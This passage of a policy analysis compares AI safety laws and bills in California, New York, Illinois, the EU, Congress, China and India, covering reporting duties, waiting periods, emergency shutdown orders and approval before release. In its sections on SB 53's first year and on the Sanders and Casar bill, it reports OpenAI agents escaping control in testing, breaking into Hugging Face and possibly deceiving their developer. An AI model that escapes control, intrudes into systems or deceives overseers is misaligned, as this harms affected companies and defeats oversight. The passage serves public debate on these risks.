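The EU's early notice contains little information, and its detailed report arrives at about the moment of release, much like California's. The main difference is that the European report goes straight to a regulator, which can ask questions and has the power to restrict a model. The EU's fines are also much larger and can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

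| Duty | Recipient | Timing | Content | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: release report | The public | Before or at release of a new or substantially modified model | Basic facts; for large developers, summaries of risk assessments | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| California: internal-use summary | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | $1 million per violation |
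| New York: release report | The public | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; large developers only |
| New York: disclosure statement | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Before developing, deploying or operating a model; renewed every two years or on a material change | Company identity, addresses, owners, contacts | $1,000 a day |
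| Illinois: release report | The public | As in California | As in California, with machine-readable summaries | $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois: audit report | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; redacted version to the public | Within 30 days of receipt, yearly from 2028 | Auditor's findings on compliance with the framework requirements | $1 million, then up to $3 million |
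| EU: Article 52 notice | European Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will | Estimated training compute and method | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| EU: model report under the Code | AI Office | Normally by release | Risks, safeguards and reasons for release | None under the Code itself; the fines above for breaching the Act |

### Proposals for a registry of models

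New York's public list will name developers, and California's reports will be scattered across company websites. Neither gives officials a single record of which large models exist. Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed such a record in a 2023 Carnegie Endowment essay, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. They argued that governments need to know what developers are building before they can regulate it sensibly, and treated registration as groundwork for later rules.

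It is easier to verify that a developer has registered a model than that it has met a duty to assess risk, because experts can disagree for years about whether a model was tested well enough. An investigator who traces a cyberattack to a particular model could also use the registry to look up who made it and whom to call. However, a registry works badly for models that foreign developers release for download, since those developers may have no office or assets in the country and their users can run the model without them.

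The United States came close to having a confidential federal notification requirement. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require companies training models above 10^26 operations to submit reports, including the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU now comes closest to combining notification with public reporting, because Article 52 of the AI Act also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk.

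### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and Wiener said in February that it was too soon to judge the law. Early that year, the Office of Emergency Services did not yet have an official reporting system and instead gave developers contact details on its website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

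The first public accusation came within weeks, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed in February that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for special safeguards on such models to prevent behaviour such as deception or sabotage of safety research. The group said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI had said that the extra safeguards applied only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to act autonomously over long periods.

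This case gives some support to reporting, because an outside group quickly compared a published promise with a release, without a subpoena, and OpenAI had to answer in public. But OpenAI had both written the promise and explained what it meant. A company that faces penalties for breaking its own framework has a reason to write a vague one. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law basically requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The Attorney General's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law.

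The July break-in at Hugging Face may have fallen outside SB 53, even though people expect an incident-reporting law to cover that sort of event. No one has reported deaths, injuries or damage near the law's $1 billion threshold, so a duty to report would probably have depended on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the definition requires. CalMatters reported that advocates of stricter regulation want a lower threshold for this reason. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

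On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that it had "misled and endangered the public" by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Press accounts describe claims under older unfair competition and public nuisance laws and do not mention SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. His office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, so the figure may well have come from that investigation. If so, the state learned about these incidents by using powers it already had. No court has ruled on the allegations.

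Ziosi and colleagues published their Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53 six days before the suit. They call the law "a critical first step" and point out that New York and Illinois have already copied its approach. They also think California needs more capacity to evaluate models, fuller reporting of serious incidents to the government, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. They consider basic implementation choices important, including which companies to cover and how detailed frameworks should be. Some of those involved have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome, including one who now works at the Office of Emergency Services and Cuéllar, who also co-wrote the registry proposal and is now at Anthropic.

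The evidence from the first year is mostly about how reporting works as a procedure, with little yet on whether it has made any model safer.

### If nobody can act on the reports

Critics object that a developer can file every document on time and still release a dangerous model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news stories, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A Stanford study, *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), concludes that the law secures only "disclosure of intent" and that catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. Even if a developer accurately described a frightening capability on the day of release, SB 53 would give no official the power to stop the release.

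Defenders can answer that people other than licensing officials act on information. Customers can choose another supplier, researchers can test a developer's claims, prosecutors can use a company's published statements against it, and legislators can write better laws. In 2024 Newsom rejected mandatory audits and a kill switch, but by September 2026 he was asking for proposals on both. However, he was responding to hacking incidents and public alarm, so this is at best weak evidence for the value of SB 53's reports.

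A better answer is that the state can add verification without requiring permission, as Illinois does with its audits. California took a smaller step in September 2026 with two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that regulate who may audit AI systems. As Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, the laws don't require developers to be audited, though an audit can reduce a developer's legal liability.

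Audits have their own problems. An Illinois auditor checks compliance with a framework the developer wrote, and a yearly audit may come months after a release. Auditors also depend on the companies for work. Rif Saurous of the testing nonprofit METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

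The four experts Newsom convened, including Hadfield, made recommendations in November that address several of these complaints. The state would set baseline safety standards itself, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days. The experts also suggested that officials might assign auditors, so that companies no longer choose their own. None of this is law yet, and legislators could not introduce bills until they returned on 7 December.

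The same recommendations would let the state order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous model. This is much weaker than an approval requirement, because developers could still release a model without permission. But including this power concedes the critics' main point, that somebody has to be able to act on what the reports contain. Even a shutdown order would come too late if a developer published a model's parameters and its risk report at the same time, as California allows.

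## The case for a waiting period and a power to block

A waiting period would close that gap. The developer would give officials its information while it still holds the only copies of the model, and officials would have a fixed number of days to object. If they miss the deadline or can't give a reason that the law recognises, the developer may deploy the model.

The main reason to check a model before release is that nobody can take back its parameters once they are published. A regulator that can only withdraw models must spot the danger before release, using whatever the developer has disclosed. A month's notice and access to the model give the regulator a fair chance of doing so, and delay the release of a harmless model by a month or two.

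A developer may release its model if officials don't object before the waiting period ends, so officials have a reason to review the most dangerous models first. They also have less leverage over developers than a licensing office would.

People who distrust regulators also have a reason to want such a law. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration is regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". The White House denies that it requires permission. A statute could make the time limit De Mooy suggested for voluntary review legally binding, require officials to give reasons, and let a judge review them.

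This rule allows a dangerous model to be released if the reviewers run out of time. At one new model a week, roughly Epoch AI's central projection for models above California's threshold, officials would have about four models to examine at any moment under a 30-day review and more than eight under a 60-day review, not counting updates. Legislators also have to decide when the review period starts. If it starts when the developer files, the developer gains by sending an incomplete file, but if it starts when officials declare the file complete, they can delay the deadline indefinitely.

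### The American AI Security Act

The bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced in November comes closest to this approach. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would first write regulations for "covered foundation models" in coordination with the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA). Before releasing a covered model, its developer would give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

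The agency could extend its 30-day review only once, by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, unless the government missed the deadline. A substantial modification would restart the process.

Gottheimer argues that the government should do the testing because outside organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace it. He has a point about clearances, since a tester who doesn't know which details of a weapon are secret can't easily tell whether a model has revealed one.

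A recommendation that a company must follow is an order, and how much it burdens the company depends on what it requires. A developer might need only a few weeks to train a model to refuse certain biology questions, but a recommendation never to publish the parameters would permanently ban one kind of release. Press accounts describe no level of harm that the NSA would have to show before making a recommendation. The bill therefore sets a strict deadline for the government but, as reported, is much looser about what justifies a recommendation, and the case for the bill is weaker on that point.

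Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill, now with the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, also applies at release. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Hugging Face break-in began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model, so a wait before release would not have applied yet.

A Senate bill would have created an AI Safety Board with 45-day access to models, but opponents blocked it in September. In July, the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) had published a draft for an AI Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The draft defines a frontier model by its performance, or the performance it could reach after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. This definition would cover a small model that was unusually good at designing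 pathogens, which a compute threshold would miss. However, the developer might not know before training that the law would apply.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill has no waiting period. A developer would publish a report before or when it releases a model, as in California. In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

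The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out two stages. The Secretary can issue a provisional order after making a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Normally the Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and present its views, but can skip these steps if the danger is too urgent to wait and the Secretary explains why in writing. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.

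If the provisional order arrives on day 0, the developer has until day 10 to ask for an expedited hearing. If it asks on day 10, the Secretary must decide by day 40. At the hearing, the developer can see the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The provisional order lapses by day 45 unless he has replaced it with a final one, which requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. A final order issued on day 45 would run to day 135. He can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

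These rules address many of the complaints about the June letter to Anthropic. An order must identify the danger with reasonable particularity and state what would end it. If the developer could fix the problem, the order must describe how. The Secretary must answer an application to lift the order within 14 days and send Congress a copy of the order within three days of issuing it. He must also publish final orders, with redactions where necessary.

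Under this bill, however, nobody could ask a judge to review a provisional order until a final order followed it, unless the claim was that the law itself is unconstitutional. So a suspension as short as Anthropic's in June could end without any judge examining the evidence for it. The federal district court in Washington could review a final order, but could set it aside only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The model would stay suspended during the case unless the court decided otherwise. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

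The bill also makes these orders the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an order issued any other way. This might not prevent another letter like the one in June. Lutnick cited emerging technologies and foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could say that an export order rested on those grounds and not on a catastrophic risk, which would leave a court to decide whether that was true.

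Without a waiting period, the Secretary needs another way to learn of a dangerous model in time. He would get incident reports, and the largest developers would have to retain private evaluators licensed by the government. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that an evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. This could warn him well before release. But the requirement covers only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, so a newer company might release a dangerous model without such a check.

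Trahan is now rewriting the bill. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, including those in the California, New York and Illinois laws. On 19 November she published a summary of a version that would keep state laws offering more protection. That version would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. She had not published the revised text by late November.

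### What else is before Congress

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) released an outline of a SAFE AI Act on the same day as Trahan's summary. Jacobs describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). She gives no threshold for deaths or damage, so the authority could cover smaller harms than the FRONTIER Act does. The sponsors also propose civil penalties and would let states go further. They are asking experts for comments before they write the bill.

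Even Senator Ted Cruz, who favours light regulation, has been negotiating over a power to block models. In September he was working on a draft bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the draft, based on a Reuters report. Developers would have to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

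These bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, unless both chambers pass them first. Democrats then take control of the House and Senate, so Thune and Cruz will lose the positions that let them bring their draft to a vote. Representative Ted Lieu, who is joining the House Democratic leadership, wants to pass his own AI Kill Switch Act before then, though it mainly provides a shutdown power for use after an incident.

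### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's essay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June for mandatory testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In October the company's representatives were showing members of Congress a draft bill based on his proposal.

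Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. No other federal department or official could suspend it. Lutnick would have had to take his evidence to court before doing what he did with only a letter in June.

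Anthropic's underlying framework would apply to companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The law firm described the bill in early November as an early, private draft.

On 30 November Amodei went considerably further, proposing five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises them. Under these principles, authorities could follow clear procedures to stop the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to society. They could also stop a model that reached a given level of capability without the safety and security measures set for that level. Neither test requires imminent harm.

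He also proposed that after a large jump in capability, a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation. The regulator could extend this period. The aim is to give human researchers time to study the model before it helps build its successor. The wait would not by itself delay sales to customers.

Anthropic is trying out a 14-day waiting period, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei proposes. During that time, it will still use models it considers safe to conduct security and safety research. Common Dreams (2026) reported that Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI thinks even the longer waits are "too fast".

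### The European power to withdraw a model

The European Commission's power is already law. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it, "where necessary and appropriate", require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before ordering a provider to reduce a risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The article sets no such condition for a withdrawal, but EU law's general requirement of proportionality would make a recall hard to defend if a smaller step would be enough.

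The Commission can first open a structured dialogue with the provider and may accept binding commitments instead of going further. A provider that refuses to comply can be fined under the Act. It can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts, but the decision stays in force unless the court suspends it.

EU law also lacks a waiting period. A provider can release its model while officials are still reading the safety report. If the model is downloadable, officials could lose the chance to act on it in an afternoon.

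### How the standards differ

| | Trigger | Time limit | What the state must show | If the state does nothing | Role of courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | First release or substantial modification of a covered model | 30 days, plus one extension of 30 | Press accounts describe no threshold of harm | Release goes ahead after the deadline | None described in press accounts |
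| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 for a final one, renewable | "Adequate evidence" at the developer's hearing; a written finding for a final order | Release goes ahead; existing orders lapse | Review of final orders only, apart from constitutional claims |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk of similar harm from one of three causes | None described in press accounts | Enough to persuade a judge | Release goes ahead | A judge decides before the model stops |
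| EU AI Act, Article 93 | "Where necessary and appropriate" | No fixed expiry | Serious and substantiated concern for risk-reduction measures; proportionality throughout | Release goes ahead | Review after the decision |

Only the American AI Security Act combines a waiting period before release with a way to stop it. The other three give the state a power to act but no guaranteed time to use it.

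The two proposals also differ in who bears the risk of a mistake. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer can contest an order only after taking the model offline, so an official's mistake can cost the company weeks of sales. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays available until a judge acts. A judge can act within hours in an emergency, but Commerce would first have to assemble a case, and anyone could download the model in the meantime. A short automatic waiting period would ease this problem by letting officials prepare their case, and the judge hear it, before a dangerous model is released.

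### Whether officials would ever use the power

Critics of the $1 billion and 50-casualty thresholds think the power to block would go unused. Baker Botts notes that none of the recently disclosed incidents at leading laboratories has caused harm on that scale. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the pressure from mandatory incident reports but says the FRONTIER Act's provisions with "actual teeth" apply only to catastrophic risk.

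The FRONTIER Act's definitions leave room to act before any harm has happened, because they require only a risk. The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. On a plain reading, the risk must exist now, but the deaths may be months away. A model that gave an amateur real help with a pathogen could qualify on the day it went on sale. Anthropic's draft, as reported, requires an imminent risk of the harm itself, which a judge might well read more strictly.

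It is less clear that Fable 5 would have qualified under either. Lutnick would have had to connect a technique for finding software flaws to a material risk of $1 billion in damage. But Anthropic's reply that other models could do the same might not have settled the matter, because the FRONTIER Act's exclusion for information that is already public counts only sources "other than a foundation model".

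The power would be useful even if it were rarely used, because a developer that knows its model can be suspended has a reason to fix it before anyone asks. Kessler was counting on that effect when he told Congress that the industry was now aware of his bureau's tools.

Both American texts also bar the government from acting by other routes, which is the harder problem. If Congress sets a high threshold and makes it the only lawful ground for acting, the government could have less power over dangerous models than it claimed in June. That may be a fair trade for published reasons and court review, but it would be a bad one if the threshold kept officials from acting against a model that was very likely to help criminals steal a few hundred million dollars.

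A better trigger might be the one in Amodei's essay, which compares a model's capabilities with its safeguards. Officials would need to prove that the model has a given capability and that the developer lacks the matching safeguard, which is easier than predicting a disaster. They would still need to measure capabilities well. But according to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so a review could give unsafe companies "a stamp of approval".

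### Companies that write their own rules

Anthropic would be subject to the bill it drafted. The draft would let laboratories pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. It would also override some state laws, including California's. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so the override is consistent with that position only if the draft counts as a strong law.

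Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, doesn't think it is. In October he called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other laboratories had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He was harsher after Amodei's November essay. He praised the essay but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had backed did none of what it recommends, and he predicted that the company would keep opposing strong laws in practice.

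One reply is that the text should be judged on its merits, regardless of who wrote it. Anthropic's casualty and damage figures match those in a bill with sponsors from both parties, and both sets are similar to California's. A company that has had its main product shut down also knows better than most people which procedures were missing. This reply supports the court hearing and the written standard quite well. It is a weaker defense of the rule that only Commerce may act, and only through a judge, because Anthropic benefits from that rule whether or not it helps anyone else.

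Legislators can also limit how much the state relies on evaluators whom companies pay. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to prove that they are independent of the industry. Evaluators could lose their licences if models they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the developer had ignored their warnings about the problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation would go further and have the government do the checking at first, since no independent private market for it exists yet. Approved private firms could gradually take over, but the government would always keep the authority to act if they failed.

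Bullock proposes settling the argument about Anthropic's motives by writing the strong federal bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether the company supports it. Amodei has promised to make advocating for such a law one of his top priorities. Trahan's rewritten bill and the SAFE AI Act could both test that promise once their sponsors publish the texts.

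## The case for approval before release

An approval requirement and a waiting period give the same result when officials can tell whether a model is safe. The case for approval therefore depends on the models that officials still can't judge when the waiting period ends.

### Why the developer should have to prove safety

Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can run it on a private machine, where nobody monitors the requests, and can train away its safeguards. A later patch doesn't reach those copies. A developer that holds a model back can still release it next month, so officials who are unsure keep both options open by refusing approval for now.

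The argument is stronger when the potential harm is very large. Suppose that reviewing a model costs society $100 million in delay, and that reviewers catch half of the dangerous models. If a dangerous model would do $10 billion of damage, review is worth its cost once more than 2% of models are dangerous. If it would do $1 trillion of damage, the threshold falls to one model in 5,000. Nobody knows these figures, though, and an official who always assumes the worst can justify refusing anything. The argument therefore depends on some evidence that a particular kind of model could do that much damage.

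A legislature could also require approval only for publishing parameters and leave hosted models, which the developer can switch off, under a milder rule.

Supporters of approval before release want the developer to carry the burden of proof because it knows the most about the model and has the training data, the test results and the engineers. If officials must prove that a model is dangerous, a developer may benefit from testing very little, because officials will have less evidence to find. Requiring the developer to prove safety means it must pay for the tests or not release the model.

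A Hawaii bill, listed by Civil Beat as *SB 2923*, would enact an extreme version of this idea. Nobody could deploy AI products in the state without giving a new office "affirmative proof establishing the product's safety". The prohibition refers to AI products in general, whereas the federal bills target the largest models.

### What scholars thought approval would need

The lawyer Andrew Tutt made an early case for approval before release in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), named after the US Food and Drug Administration. He argued that criminal law and lawsuits would not be enough to deal with the harms of complex algorithms. He proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by their design, complexity and potential for harm. It could keep some off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective, and could also require disclosure and restrict use. Tutt thought this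 would require national uniformity, expert judgement and political independence. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who shut a model down by letter in June 2026, does not have that independence.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, applied the idea to the most capable general-purpose models. They saw three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly, developers struggle to stop misuse of a deployed model, and models can spread quickly through publication or theft. They asked governments to develop safety standards first and to require registration and reporting. A government could enforce the standards by giving a supervisor powers over developers or by requiring licences.

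They thought licences were justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They warned that licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023. They also thought governments might have to license development as well as deployment, since someone could steal a model before its release. Models have since found previously unknown software flaws and broken into a company, which partly meets their first condition. It is harder to say that other approaches have failed, because the state reporting laws are so new.

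Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). By "approval regulation" they mean a system in which the state sets a minimum of experiments and grants a licence that depends at least partly on the results. They found four ways in which frontier AI fits this badly:

- Officials need to know what the product is. A pill stays the same after approval, but a model gets updates, extra training and new tools.
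- They need to know roughly which harms to test for. With AI, they may be unable even to list the possible harms, let alone put probabilities on them.
- The risks can spread beyond the person who uses the product.
- Many companies share the work of building, adapting and supplying an AI system, so there may be no single applicant who can answer for it.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval. They think governments could learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods, which would help with some of the four problems.

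### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Blumenthal said that companies had rushed unsafe products to market, often without basic testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

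The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a partly classified testing programme. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the Secretary needed, which could include the model's code, training data and parameters. A developer that didn't comply could not deploy its model, whether by selling access or by publishing the parameters. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

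The bill sets no standard that a model must meet before release, though people often describe it as an approval bill. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found, but the bill doesn't let officials refuse a release because of those findings. A developer that had cooperated fully could release its model the same day it received a report that the model helps people make weapons.

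The bill also sets no time limit for the tests and doesn't define what it means to "participate". If the department were still testing after four months, it would be unclear whether a developer that released its model was in breach. With fines starting at $1 million a day, most companies would probably wait, so the department could delay a release even though it has no power to refuse one.

The bill's sponsors seem to have meant the programme as preparation for stricter regulation. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended standards and licensing requirements based on the test results. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This approach is close to what Carpenter and Ezell recommend,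 because officials would learn to test models before they had to decide whether to approve them.

Senator Marsha Blackburn has included an evaluation programme with the same name in a much broader bill, according to her office's summary. Hawley's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* recorded no further action by June 2026.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would begin as a moratorium and later become an approval system.

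The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. In an early summary, Sanders and Casar defined this as AI that could match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", a description some people would apply to models already on sale. When they introduced the bill, they had narrowed the definition to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to their announcement in the Orlando Advocate.

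Sanders's proposed superintelligence ban would also immediately pause work on other advanced AI. The threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the one in Hawley's bill, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That could take a long time, because a president or Senate that disliked the department could leave its posts empty. The pause would then continue even though nobody had found anything wrong with a model.

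After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before developing a model and get final approval before deploying it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Anderljung and colleagues discussed this combination of development and deployment licences, which would address risks that arise during development, before release.

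The department could also order a dangerous system to be taken offline, modified or disabled, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide). Companies that broke the law could lose their authorisation and forfeit assets, and some individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

Sanders and Casar would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call. Crowell & Moring add the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face have already shown this ability. A strict official might therefore have to refuse most new frontier models until their developers had trained it out of them, which nobody knows how to do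 reliably.

Defending the bill, Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to pause or stop if their models outpaced their safeguards, and says that none has taken meaningful steps to honour that promise. That claim is too strong, since OpenAI paused some training during the summer. But a company can drop a promise whenever it likes, which it can't do with a statute.

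The bill was still in committee in November. The Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass in an article in the Los Angeles Times (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Democrats have since won both chambers, but President Trump could still veto it. Semafor reports that Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, has also called for certifying new models.

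### China's filing system

China already operates a system close to pre-release approval. Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, requires a company offering a public service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Article 2 exempts companies and institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public.

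In practice, companies treat registration of a chatbot as permission to launch it, although the written rules appear to require only notification. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, to which Article 17 refers, give a company ten working days after launch to file, and the regulator 30 working days to register a complete filing. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials of the Cyberspace Administration of China were asking companies' models long lists of questions, many of them about politics. An employee of one company said its model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear, and that the whole process took months.

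The standard is unusually precise. TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". A model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 or more test questions. It must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A recommended national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

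The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, so a form of approval can operate at scale without halting an industry. But the tests mostly measure what a chatbot will say, and would provide little evidence of whether a model could carry out a cyberattack. The Measures also regulate services and contain nothing about publishing a model's parameters, the step nobody can reverse.

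### India's two-week experiment

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory requiring online platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Platforms also had to label these models as fallible, and the ministry asked them to report on their compliance within 15 days.

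The advisory didn't say how much testing was enough, how to apply for permission, what officials would look for or when they would answer. After start-ups protested, the minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar said it was aimed at large platforms and did not apply to start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that still required labels but no longer required permission.

A few days earlier, Chandrasekhar had accused Google's chatbot Gemini of breaking Indian law with an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, so the episode also gave critics reason to suspect that officials would use the permission requirement to protect politicians. The episode is weak evidence of how a statute with a threshold, a deadline and trained reviewers would work.

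### No agreed standard, and too few people to apply it

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) raises the problem of standards. A licensing office needs criteria for judging applications, but experts don't agree on what makes a general-purpose model safe enough or how to test for it. The goals also conflict, since a model that refuses every question about viruses is harder for terrorists to misuse but less useful to doctors.

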